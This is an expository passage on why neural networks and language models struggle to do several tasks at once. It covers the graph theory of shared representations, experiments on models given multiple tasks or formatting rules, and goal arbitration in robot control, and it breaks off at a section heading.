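$$P(s\mid x,\text{prompt})=\frac{P(x\mid s)\,P(s\mid\text{prompt})}{P(x\mid\text{prompt})}$$

If *x* is "an", "bookkeeper" is no longer possible, and the probability of "accountant" rises to 87.5% and that of "auditor" to 12.5%. If *x* is "a", which happens in one run out of five, "bookkeeper" is the only option, even though it started well behind "accountant". The article can limit the choice of noun in this way without the model having a plan.

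Most words rule out fewer continuations than "an" does. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments with couplets, the models often returned to the original rhyme when the researchers stopped pushing them towards a new one, even if they had written the rest of the line while being pushed. Words that fit both rhymes left the models free to use either.

### False starts

If written text narrows the options, plans should become firmer as a model writes more. Yan and colleagues argue that they do, and that early plans are often slightly wrong. They describe the model's expectations about a continuation *s* with Bayes' rule:

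$$P(s\mid\text{prompt})\propto P(\text{prompt}\mid s)\,P(s)$$

$P(s)$ is how likely the continuation $s$ is, based on similar tasks in training, and $P(\text{prompt}\mid s)$ is how well the prompt fits that continuation. Because people write somewhat differently from the model, Yan and colleagues expect a human prompt to leave the model less certain, so that $P(s)$ dominates at first. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar and the plan moves towards the task in the prompt.

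They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In one experiment, the models wrote lists of 60 random guesses at the heights of British adults, with a different starting number for each of 69 lists. At each comma, the researchers tried to predict the third number ahead from the model's internal vectors. These predictions improved as the lists grew, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation between lists for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

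Yan and colleagues interpret the improvement as stronger planning, but the experiment only measured whether the numbers were predictable. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 has very predictable future output but doesn't need a plan. The height lists could also have become easier to predict just by becoming more regular, especially because the models always wrote the most likely token instead of sampling.

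In the other experiment, which had a correct answer, the models read 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the list. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged about −2, and later numbers moved back towards the true mean. The researchers then replaced the 64 numbers in the model's prompt with the 64 it had generated, and the first number it produced from the new prompt averaged 9.4.

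This supports a false start that the model corrects as it writes, but the results were mixed when the model's own text was used as a prompt. Across seven means, Llama's first number moved significantly closer to the truth in three cases and significantly further away in two. Qwen's errors were smaller to begin with and did not change significantly for any of the means. Yan and colleagues caution that free text may behave differently. In a list of random numbers, a model can correct a poor first guess by writing better numbers afterwards, but in a sentence or a program, later words usually have to fit the mistake.

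## Why shared representations limit multitasking

A plan helps a model fit together the words in one task, but a system doing two unrelated tasks at once has to keep the tasks separate, which is hard if both use the same internal representations. Psychologists and mathematicians developed a theory of this problem, mainly to explain why people are so bad at doing two demanding things at once, and tested it on artificial neural networks.

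People can combine some pairs of tasks but not others. In a 1975 experiment by Shaffer, participants learned fairly quickly to repeat spoken words aloud while typing a written text. But typing the spoken words while reading the text aloud was close to impossible, even after long practice. Both pairs use the ears, eyes, voice and hands. Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014), in *Multitasking versus multiplexing*, attribute the difference to the representations that link what people perceive to how they respond. Repeating speech needs only representations of sounds, and copying text needs only representations of spelling. Typing speech and reading aloud each need both kinds, but for different words, so the two tasks interfere.

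Feng and colleagues argue that the limit on multitasking can arise wherever two tasks compete for the same representation. An older explanation is that the mind has a single central processor that can handle only one demanding task at a time. In Feng and colleagues' account, mental control prevents interference by holding some of the competing tasks back. It looks like the cause of the limit because people use it whenever tasks compete.

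### The Stroop task as a graph

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word and name the colour of its ink. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word GREEN appears in red ink than when the word RED does. Reading the word is a stronger habit than naming the colour, and both lead to a spoken response.

In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues define a task as a one-to-one mapping from a set of inputs, such as colours, to a set of responses, such as spoken words. When a network does two tasks at once, their inputs must be able to vary independently.

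They draw the network as a graph. Each set of internal representations is a node on the left, each set of responses is a node on the right, and each task is a line between two nodes. Two tasks can interfere in either of two situations:

- **They share a node.** Colour naming and word reading both end at speech.
- **A third task links them.** Suppose a person has to say the ink colour and press a button that depends on the word. These tasks have no node in common, but word reading connects the word to speech.

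In the second case, to do both tasks, the network has to activate its representation of the word to press the button and its speech responses to name the colour. These are the two ends of the word-reading pathway, so the word also affects what the network says. In this theory, control signals act on whole nodes, so they can't shut off the connection between the two ends while leaving both active.

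A second representation of the word, connected only to the buttons, would solve the problem. Two inputs (colour and word) and two outputs (speech and buttons) make four tasks. In Musslick and colleagues' simple model, a network that shares its representations needs four hidden units and eight connections for these tasks, but can do only one at a time. With separate representations, it needs eight hidden units and sixteen connections, and can do two at once.

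### Counting the tasks that can run together

A group of tasks can run at the same time if no two of them share a node and no other task links any two of them. Mathematicians call such a group an induced matching. The network's multitasking capacity is the number of tasks in its largest induced matching.

This example uses three inputs (colour, word and shape) and three outputs (speech, button presses and eye movements). The last column of the table counts only pairs of tasks that differ in both input and output.

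| Network | Tasks it can do | Most at once | Pairs that can run together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour to speech, word to buttons, shape to eyes | 3 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, plus colour to buttons | 4 | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| The same, plus word to eyes and shape to speech | 6 | 2 | 3 of 9 |
| Every input to every output | 9 | 1 | 0 of 18 |

Adding one task to the three separate pathways lowers the number of tasks that can run at once from three to two, because the new connection links colour naming with the word-and-button task. In the fully connected network, every pair of tasks is linked this way, so only one can run at a time.

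A network could do all nine tasks and still run three at once if each task had its own internal representation, but it would then need nine sets of representations instead of three.

### How capacity changes with sharing and size

Even in a large network, some sharing between pathways can limit how many tasks the network performs well at once. Feng and colleagues simulated networks with 10 to 1,000 pathways and found how many simultaneous tasks gave the best overall performance. In the results that Musslick and colleagues reproduce, overlapping pathways conflicted 75% of the time. When a pathway overlapped with 20% of the others, the best number of tasks stayed below 14 in one of the two models, even in the largest networks. Across a wide range of settings, the limit was between 10 and 30 tasks, which is still more than people manage.

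These were two particular models, but Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, looked for limits that hold for any arrangement of connections. They also wanted a better measure of multitasking capacity, because a network can have one large group of compatible tasks and still fail on the tasks someone needs. For example, the six-task network in the table can run two tasks at once, but it can run only one of colour to speech, word to buttons and shape to eyes, because each pair of those three is linked.

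Their measure is the share of tasks that can run together in the worst case:

$$\alpha(k)=\min_{|M|=k}\;\max_{M'\subseteq M}\frac{|M'|}{k}$$

Here $M$ is any set of $k$ tasks with no inputs or outputs in common, and $M'$ is a subset of $M$ that can run without interference. For the six-task network, $\alpha(3)$ is 1/3.

Suppose a network has *n* nodes on each side and each node has *d* connections. Alon and colleagues proved that

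$$\alpha(n)\le\frac{9}{\sqrt d}$$

The limit depends on how much the tasks share, not on the size of the network. If each node has 900 connections, there is some set of *n* tasks in which at most 30% can run together. With 8,100 connections per node, the limit falls to 10%. The formula sets no limit below 81 connections, where the right-hand side is greater than 1. Alon and colleagues also constructed networks that come close to $1/\sqrt d$, so a much stricter general limit isn't possible.

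The result is weaker when some nodes have many more connections than others. If *d* is the average number of connections, the limit is proportional to $(\log n/d)^{1/3}$, so it becomes restrictive only when *d* is well above the logarithm of *n*. Extra layers make the limit stricter. It is proportional to $1/d^{1/2}$ with two layers of nodes and $1/d^{2/3}$ with three. Some networks can still run at least half of any sufficiently small set of tasks at once.

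Because a worst case may be rare, *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) compares the largest number of tasks a network can run at once with the number expected when tasks are selected at random. If the average amount of sharing stays the same, the maximum grows in proportion to the size of the network, but the expected number grows much more slowly. The six-task network, for example, can run two tasks at once, but only for three of the nine suitable pairs.

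Part of the slow growth follows from the definition, because if a situation calls for five tasks, even an enormous network can't do more than five. The result therefore supports the claim that the maximum is a poor guide to everyday performance more strongly than the claim that large networks are bad at multitasking.

Petri and colleagues also checked the theory on 480 small trained networks, each with 4 to 30 tasks. They recorded the average activity for each task and treated two tasks as sharing a representation if their patterns correlated above 0.8. The resulting graph predicted almost perfectly how many tasks a network could do at once with 90% accuracy. However, the researchers had fixed some weights so that tasks with the same input would use the same representation. The experiment shows that the graph predicts interference once tasks share representations, but not how much sharing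 would develop if those weights were trained too.

The graph also treats interference as all or nothing. If the word is RED and the ink is red, the two pathways lead to the same response and sharing does no harm. Musslick and Cohen found that the damage from shared representations depends on how much the tasks conflict.

### Why networks share anyway

Sharing speeds up learning. If four tasks all start from the colour of an object, training on any of them improves the same representation of colour. Musslick and colleagues calculated the benefit for a simplified network with linear units:

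$$t^2\propto\frac{kQ}{M}$$

Here *t* is the number of training steps needed to learn all the tasks, *M* is the number of tasks that use the same kind of input, and *Q* is the largest number of tasks the network can do at once. The constant *k* covers factors such as the learning rate. With *M* = 4, a network that can do four tasks at once needs twice as many training steps as a network that can do only one at a time.

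Musslick and colleagues tested whether sharing itself causes the difference by giving nonlinear networks different starting weights that pushed them towards shared or separate representations. The networks that began with more sharing multitasked worse, both when the tasks used exactly the same input features and when the tasks had no features in common. Sharing sped up learning only in the first of these cases.

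*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) reports the same trade-off in a deep network that processed images. A simulated drone over an ocean received two inputs, a GPS position and a camera picture. It had two possible outputs, a location in the picture and a type of object, such as a whale or a boat. Pairing each input with each output gave four tasks, and the drone could do two at once if they used different inputs and different outputs.

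In the first experiment, the researchers controlled how many hidden units the tasks shared. More overlap led to faster learning but more errors when the drone did two tasks together. Some errors remained even with no overlap, so shared units were not the only source of interference. In a second experiment, the network could learn which units to use for each task. The more often it practised two tasks at once, the more it separated their representations, especially in later layers, and the more slowly it learned.

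Whether separation is worth the extra training depends on the cost of doing tasks one after another. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, calculated the break-even point. In their model, a correct answer earns 1 point, but an agent with shared representations has to work through the tasks in order and loses *C* points on the second task, 2*C* on the third, and so on. The two options are equally good when

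$$C=\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[m]\,(1-S_{\text{sep}}/S_{\text{sh}})}{\mathbb{E}[m(m-1)]}$$

where *m* is the number of tasks that arrive together, and $S_{\text{sep}}$ and $S_{\text{sh}}$ are the expected successes per task over the whole period with separate and shared representations. Suppose one or two tasks arrive with equal probability, and slower learning gives the separate representations only 80% as many successes. The break-even cost is then 0.6 points. If waiting costs less than that, sharing is better.

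An agent that plans only a short way ahead, or values early rewards more, has less reason to accept slow learning. In Sagiv and colleagues' simulations, the agent often chose shared representations, which are faster to learn, even though separate ones would eventually have performed better. People's difficulty with multitasking may reflect a similar preference for learning quickly.

Ravi and colleagues built a learner that had to choose between doing the drone's tasks one at a time and doing them together, without knowing the penalty for working in sequence. Over 5,000 trials, it trained the network using the strategy it chose. It used the rewards so far to estimate how each strategy would improve, sampled one plausible forecast for each from those estimates, and picked the strategy with the higher total reward in its forecast. This made it experiment more at first and less as its estimates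 became more certain.

The learner usually earned almost as much as the better of the two fixed strategies. It did worst when the two strategies were nearly equal, because it spent longer trying both. It chose to do tasks one at a time less often as the penalty for waiting rose. Sharing representations seemed to become more valuable when the inputs were noisy, perhaps because learning from unclear data in one task could help with the others.

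### Features stored in overlapping directions

The graph shows only whether two tasks share a representation, but real networks often represent concepts as directions in a high-dimensional space, and directions can overlap to any degree.

Suppose a network stores "red" as (1, 0) and "hot" as (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1. A later component measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the network's current state by that feature's vector. If only "red" is present, the reading for "hot" is

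$$(1,0)\cdot(0.6,0.8)=0.6$$

although nothing hot has been mentioned. If one task involves a red object while another depends on whether something is hot, the first can disturb the second.

Larger spaces reduce the problem. In a space with *D* dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt D$, which is 0.016 for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The disturbances from *m* active features add up to roughly

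$$\sqrt{m/D}$$

With 25 features active, interference is about 0.08, compared with a reading of 1 for an active feature. With 1,000 active, it is about 0.49. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at once. The estimate assumes random directions, but training may separate features that often appear together or align related ones.

Some overlap between representations is unavoidable in current language models. For example, the J-lens vectors found in Claude models in 2026 outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. This overlap may be one reason the J-space holds so few unrelated words, but it may also be that the model selected only the words it needed.

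How much tasks share also depends on which parts of a model one compares. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits for different tasks overlapped far more in layers than in neurons, so a graph with layers as nodes would greatly exaggerate the conflict between the tasks.

### The binding problem

A network can represent every feature correctly and still lose track of which features belong together. Suppose it has one number each for red, blue, circle and square, in that order, and represents a scene by adding up its objects. A red circle and a blue square give

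$$(1,0,1,0)+(0,1,0,1)=(1,1,1,1)$$

A blue circle and a red square give

$$(0,1,1,0)+(1,0,0,1)=(1,1,1,1)$$

The two sums are identical, so no later component can determine which object was red. If the network gets this wrong, it swaps the two objects' features, which is a binding error. Unlike the interference between "red" and "hot", this error happens even though all four features have perfectly separate directions.

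One remedy is to give each combination, such as "red circle", its own feature. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, this takes 100 features instead of 20. Musslick and colleagues point out that this is the same choice as between shared and separate representations of tasks. A network can also process one object at a time, or store each object in a different place. If the first four numbers describe the object on the left and another four describe the object on the right, the two scenes have different representations.

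Transformers can store objects in different places because each token has its own residual stream. In He and Wu's test with the table of locker codes, for example, the model could look up a code by name without combining all the names and codes in one vector.

This kind of lookup may not work the same way everywhere. The box circuits that Rai and colleagues found suggest that a model uses partly different components for different positions in a list.

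Cheng and colleagues caused an error in Llama 3 8B by mentioning Honda. The error resembles a failure of binding, as if the model had attached a property of the car company to the film. But the sentence about Honda didn't contain the word "Japanese", so mentioning Honda may simply have made the model more likely to output a word associated with the company. A clearer test would state the properties of two objects and check whether the model swaps them.

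### Which limits carry over to transformers

The theory's main assumption is that tasks that share learned weights also share the activity those weights produce. This is only partly true of transformers. Every token position uses the same weights, so the model can learn from every position, but each position has its own vector. A layer can process "red" at one position and "green" at another without adding them together. Across positions, a transformer therefore gets much of the learning benefit of shared weights without the same conflict.

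Ravi and colleagues mention a similar solution, which is to run a separate copy of the network for each task, but they consider it inefficient because memory and computation grow with the number of tasks. Transformers already use much of that extra memory and computation, since they compute a separate vector for every token.

Attention also weakens the assumption about links between tasks. The theory's control signals switch whole nodes on and off, whereas an attention head sets a separate weight for each pair of positions. When a model has to name the ink colour, a head could give the colour's position a weight of 0.95 and the word's position 0.05. At another position, the same head could reverse these weights. The softmax function never makes a weight exactly zero, so a little of the wrong information gets through, but much less than if both connections were fully open.

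These advantages are smaller within a single position, where an attention head has only one set of attention weights, which must sum to 1. If two tasks need the same head to read from different places, more weight for one means less for the other. The model can use a different head for each task, but then it is relying on separate components, as the theory predicts. An ordinary language model also produces only one next token per forward pass. If two tasks require different words at that point, the model has to produce them one after the other, however well it has separated the tasks internally.

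The theory allows several components to use one representation at the same time. For example, the components that retrieve a country's capital, language and continent can all read "France" at once. Conflict arises when one task needs "France" and another needs "China" in the same place. The J-space swaps didn't test this case.

Researchers could use Petri and colleagues' method to test transformers directly. They would record a transformer's average activity on each of many tasks, draw the graph, and check whether it predicts which pairs of tasks interfere when the model does both in one forward pass. They would need a separate graph for each layer and token position, because two tasks that interfere at the final position may use completely separate representations a few tokens earlier.

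## What language models do when given several tasks at once

The theory of shared representations predicts a conflict when two tasks need the same representation at the same time. But when a prompt contains several tasks, the model doesn't always have to do them simultaneously. If a user asks for a summary and the answer to a sum, the model can write one and then the other. It is less free to separate the tasks if it must work out the sum silently while copying a sentence. And if the examples in a prompt point to two different tasks, the model has to divide a single next-token distribution between them. Experiments on these three situations measure different things, and some of the reported drops in performance have causes other than interference.

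### Two tasks in one distribution

Language models can pick up a task from examples alone. After lines such as "11 + 26 → 37", a model continues "91 + 83 →" with "174". Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of several tasks in the same prompt. One set contained sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, with 20 examples of each in random order, followed by a new sum. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave noticeable probability to the correct answers for at least two of the tasks. The same happened with three other sets of tasks. Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition and describe it as a weighted average:

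$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})\approx\sum_{\text{task}}P(\text{output}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\,P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$$

A model that did two equally common tasks perfectly would give each answer a probability of 50%. The real models split the probability less evenly, with Llama giving more to digits and Qwen giving more to English words. When a task asked for the last letter of a word, all three models gave the right answer almost no probability.

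Language models can divide probability between the answers to several tasks without having trained on mixed prompts. Researchers trained a small model, with 86 million parameters, to return one character from a string of eight. Each training prompt showed examples for only one position. When a later prompt mixed examples for the second and sixth characters in equal numbers, the model gave each character about half the probability. When the researchers changed the proportions of examples, the probabilities shifted with them.

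Xiong and colleagues also prove that a seven-layer transformer can produce such mixtures. In their construction, different attention heads run every task on every example and compare the results with the answers shown. The network averages these comparisons to find the share of examples that fit each task, then weights each task's answer to the new question by that share. The proof doesn't establish that trained models work this way. In trained models, the researchers studied task vectors, which represent a task internally and can stand in for the examples. A weighted average of several task vectors could reproduce the mixed output.

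The mixture of tasks ends once the model samples a token that fits only one of them. Suppose half the examples add 2 and half add 6, and the new number is 47, so the possible answers are 49 and 53. A model that writes one digit at a time first samples either "4" or "5", and then only one task fits. If the new number is 43, the possible answers are 45 and 49. Both start with "4", so both tasks remain possible until the model samples the second digit.

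The probability of a long answer can exaggerate how much the model computes in one pass. The model only has to work out that the sum is between 100 and 199 to begin "cent soixante-quatorze", the French for 174, and later passes can supply the rest. The small model's one-character answers are better evidence that a single pass can compute two answers. But both tasks use the same input, so they don't meet the graph theory's definition of multitasking, which requires inputs that can vary independently.

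### A silent task during a visible one

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments in which Claude models copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while thinking about something else. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens partway through "crookedly", a word unrelated to the silent task. When the models were told to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top word in a range of layers. When they were told to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" in successively later layers.

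Finding a concept in the lens doesn't prove that the model was deliberately holding it in mind, because mentioning the concept or the sum in the prompt had almost as much effect as an instruction to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about it barely reduced its presence, although calling it irrelevant did.

The researchers then gave the model two silent tasks at once: thinking about citrus fruits and thinking about farm animals. Words for both could appear at the same token. Where one concept was among the lens's top ten words, the other was too 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that took the two readings from separate prompts, so the concepts hardly affected each other.

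A concept and a calculation did not mix in this way. They shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control, so the two tasks apparently used different tokens. In one example, fruit words appeared in the middle of "crookedly" and the number seven appeared at the next word, "on".

Combining the two tasks impaired the calculation more than the concept. The calculation's answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when the model had no concept to hold, and in 72% when it did. These figures measure whether the answer was readable inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether the model would have answered correctly if asked.

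### Counting with a second task

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count the exact number of identical items in a row, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and scored their answers. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it usually gets the count exactly right. Beyond that length, accuracy collapses abruptly.

To test whether a second task lowers this capacity, they put one before the row and asked for both answers. The second task was either to follow a chain of pointers or to apply a rule to a row or grid of digits and report a count from the result. They set the rule tasks at 60% of the load each model could manage when given that task alone. Two controls added text but little work: a grid with its answer printed in the prompt, and a passage with a reading question.

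The table gives each model's counting capacity as a share of its capacity without a second task, averaged over five runs. With no second task, Gemini 3.7 Flash could count to about 357 and Claude Sonnet 5 to about 95.

| Text before the row | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with its answer printed | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Reading question | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Chain of pointers | 0.93 | 0.67 |
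| Rule on a row | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Rule on a grid | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Only the chain of pointers had an effect clearly larger than that of the controls. It reduced Sonnet's capacity to between 62 and 64 in all five runs, although Sonnet followed the chain correctly every time. Occasional runs without the chain also broke down at about this length, so the chain may have made a rare failure happen consistently. Gemini's drop with the grid rule might be due to chance, since its results varied widely and the control grid alone lowered the average to 0.91.

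In single runs, the row rule seemed to lower Gemini's capacity by 36% and Sonnet's by 28%. Over five runs, however, Gemini's average was slightly higher with the rule than without it, and Sonnet's was about the same as with the controls.

Doing two tasks at once can also reduce accuracy on the second task. Sonnet's counting was no worse with the grid rule than with the reading question, but it got only 65% of the grids right, even though the load was well within its capacity when it had no row to count. Scoring only the counting would not have revealed this.

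Dai and Fan conclude that their evidence is consistent with a shared resource but also with other kinds of interference. The tasks also weren't strictly simultaneous, because Gemini reasons before it answers and Sonnet typically used about 800 tokens of reasoning when it had a grid to work on.

Repeating the test on three open-weight models that had to answer immediately did not work, because the models solved at most 7% of the rule problems and so had no real second task. Even so, the two controls cut one model's counting capacity to 56% and 52% of normal. Extra text can therefore reduce counting capacity as much as a second task seems to.

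### Forgotten formatting rules

Everyday prompts are more likely to combine a task with rules about how to present the result. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) started with 90 prompts that each contained a writing task and a rule that a program could check, such as using only capitals, avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. Mittal then added other questions to them. On the original prompts, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the rule 86–89% of the time. This fell to 79–84% with one maths problem added and 67–72% with five.

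Adding a maths problem reduced compliance with some rules far more than others. Models mostly still followed bans on commas or particular words, but DeepSeek's success rate at ending with a set phrase fell by 50 percentage points. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every token, while a closing phrase matters only after hundreds of tokens of other work, by which time the rule has lost influence. With only six prompts per rule, the figures for individual rules are rough.

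An ambiguous request could also produce this pattern. Mittal introduced each extra question with "Additionally, please also complete the following". A model told to end an essay with a certain phrase might do so and then solve the extra maths problem. Her program checked the whole response, so it would count this as a failure. A rule requiring exactly three bullet points has the same problem if the model uses more bullets in its second answer. A ban on commas is much less ambiguous, because it is natural to apply it to the whole response.

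Mittal found that compliance reached 90–100% when the prompts made the rule more prominent and ended with a reminder, but these prompts also left out the original writing task, so the model had one job instead of two. With a single maths problem, its responses were about half as long. A separate experiment compared matched prompts with and without the closing reminder, each with one or more rules. The reminder raised compliance by only 2 to 6 points on average, and in some conditions compliance fell.

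Interference can also happen in reverse, when rules make the answers worse. Mittal reports that o4-mini's accuracy on maths problems dropped from 93% to 27%, but the two figures come from different amounts of work.

| Prompt | o4-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One problem, no formatting rule | 93.3% |
| One problem, with a rule | 85.9% |
| Three problems, with a rule | 26.7% |
| Five problems, with a rule | 53.7% |

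Adding the rule to a single problem lowered the score by about 7 points. The rest of the drop could come from the extra problems, the rule or the combination of the two, and telling these apart would require results for three problems without a rule. The amount of work can't fully explain the drop, since o4-mini did twice as well on five problems as on three.

### Several rules at once

Following many rules gets harder even if they don't interfere. If a model follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that it follows them all is

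$$P(\text{all})=p^n$$

A model that follows each of five rules 95% of the time would follow all five only 77% of the time, if its failures were independent. Researchers looking for interference therefore need to find a steeper drop than this. Mittal measured how often responses satisfied every rule, with and without maths problems in the same prompt.

| Rules | Maths problems | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
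|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 97% | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 0 | 55% | 65% | 95% |
| 1 | 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 62% | 70% | 85% |
| 5 | 3 | 33% | 65% | 75% |

Without maths problems, o4-mini followed all three rules 97% of the time, or about 99% per rule. At that rate it should have followed all five about 96% of the time, but it did so only 55% of the time. DeepSeek's score fell just as suddenly, but Llama's did not. The rules may have interfered with one another, or the sets of five may have included harder rules or awkward combinations. Mittal used only ten prompts per condition in a single run, so the exact numbers are uncertain. She notes that performance on FollowBench, an earlier benchmark, also declined as the number of constraints increased.

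### Second tasks compared with confusing prompts

Adding a second task makes a prompt longer and often messier, and either change could lower accuracy. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) kept the main problem the same and changed one aspect of the prompt at a time. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems, chains of facts and analogies with a hidden rule. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

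| Change to the prompt | Maths | Chains of facts | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also remember three words | +0.2 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Also count a keyword | −6.1 | −2.4 | −4.2 |
| Also do arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | −6.4 |
| Shuffle statements across problems | −34.4 | −14.2 | −31.2 |
| Leave part of the question to be inferred | −7.9 | −36.9 | −11.3 |

Adding a second task lowered scores somewhat, but shuffling the statements lowered them much more, even though the only extra work was finding the right ones. The scores cover only the main problem, so a model that ignored the second task might have scored just as well as it did without one.

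Adding unrelated problems to the prompt had little effect on performance in maths and chains of facts until many had been added. Performance on analogies fell sooner, probably because each extra analogy suggested another possible rule. Gupta and colleagues conclude that added text does the most harm when it competes with the information the model needs.

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) used a control to separate the effect of doing a second task from the effect of reading jumbled text. They inserted sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". In one condition, the model had to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence. In the control, it read the same text but ignored the sums.

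The study focused on sentences that describe unlikely events, such as a cocktail blending a bartender, which people under pressure tend to misread as the more plausible event. Four of the seven models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3) generally made about as many mistakes on these sentences when they ignored the sums as when they solved them, so the extra text alone was enough to explain their loss of accuracy. GPT-4o did worse on most types of unlikely sentence when it had to solve the sums, which is better evidence that one task interfered with the other. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar but much smaller effect and stayed close to 100% accuracy.

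### When written reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can do tasks one at a time that they would otherwise have to combine internally. This may be why o3-mini and o4-mini did so well on the jumbled sentences, although they differ from the other models in other ways too.

Dai and Fan made a more direct comparison by testing the same models with reasoning on and off. Across 77 models, the median change in counting capacity was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. In another task, models had to track four objects through a series of swaps. Of the 13 models compared, 12 could follow longer series with reasoning on, and the median improvement was a factor of 4.6.

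Dai and Fan's explanation is that notes help only if the model can connect them to a place in the input. When tracking swapped objects, the model can write down where each object is after the twelfth swap, then find the thirteenth and continue. But when it counts a row of identical letters, the note "40 so far" doesn't show which letter it stopped at.

Formatting rules are a different problem because they are already written in the prompt. Although o4-mini reasons before it answers, adding other tasks lowered its compliance with them by 9 points on average, compared with 10 for DeepSeek and 6 for Llama. Reasoning might help more if the model drafted its answer and checked it against the rules, but Mittal did not test this.

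Newer models can still count only a limited number of items. Across the 205 models that Dai and Fan tested, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The median rose only 1.6-fold between the earliest and latest release years, while the amount of text models accept grew about 80-fold. Capacity fell between some versions, such as from 622 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 133 in Opus 4.8, although the later model did better on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

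The evidence on other limits is older or comes from smaller models. The three models in Mittal's study date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest in Gupta and colleagues' study has 14 billion parameters. These results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

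## Choosing one action when several goals compete

A language model can usually finish one task before it starts the next, but a robot with two goals often can't, because every movement affects both. Driving towards its charging station may take it away from the parcel it was supposed to fetch. It needs a rule for turning several preferences into one action, and the simplest is to rank the goals in advance.

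### Layers that override one another

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a controller built out of layers. Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, layer 1 makes it wander, and layer 2 sends it towards distant places that look reachable. All the layers run at once, with no central controller and no shared memory. If layers conflict, a higher one can replace a message inside a lower one with its own for a fixed time. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

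A higher layer replaces only particular messages in the layers below, so the robot can still avoid obstacles while it wanders. Layer 0 normally turns the robot away from nearby obstacles. To make the robot wander, layer 1 substitutes a heading that already takes those obstacles into account, and layer 0 can still stop the robot if something is straight ahead. If a higher layer fails to produce a result in time, the lower layers keep running without it.

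A fixed ranking works less well when a goal's importance depends on the situation. Brooks gives the example of a robot inspecting railway track, which should give much higher priority to getting off the rails once it detects a train, but still has to keep its balance. In a layered controller, the designer has to anticipate such cases and build in how the robot should respond.

Brooks's robot sometimes got stuck because one module combined goals instead of ranking them. The module treated the destination as an attracting force and obstacles as repelling forces, and steered by their sum. If a sonar error put the destination behind a wall, the robot drove towards the wall until the forces nearly cancelled, then stopped. Another module detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new destination.

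### Votes with weights

In DAMN, Rosenblatt's navigation system, control programs vote on steering commands instead of overriding one another. Each program gives every command a vote between −1 and +1. An arbiter multiplies each vote by its program's weight, adds up the results for each command and picks the command with the highest total.

Vehicles reached their goals without hitting anything when avoiding obstacles had a weight of 0.75 and seeking the goal had a weight of 0.25. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 also worked, so the exact numbers didn't matter much there. A separate component can change the weights during a mission, which would help with the approaching train.

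However, a vote of +1 has no fixed meaning. The designer of one program might use it for an action that slightly shortens the route, while the designer of another might use it for one that narrowly avoids danger.

### Adding up long-term values

Reinforcement learning gives the scores a definite meaning. The Q-value of an action *a* in a situation *s* is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows a given policy, which is its rule for choosing later actions:

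$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward *t* steps from now. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from several parts, each with its own reward. Every part estimates the Q-value of every action for its own goal, and an arbiter takes the action with the highest total:

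$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

Adding Q-values makes sense if the agent's overall reward is the sum of the parts' rewards. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that the overall Q-value is then the sum of the separate Q-values, and the same holds for weighted sums. The proof assumes that all the parts evaluate the same policy. If they don't, the arbiter can add up rewards that the agent could never collect together.

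### A system that waits for ever

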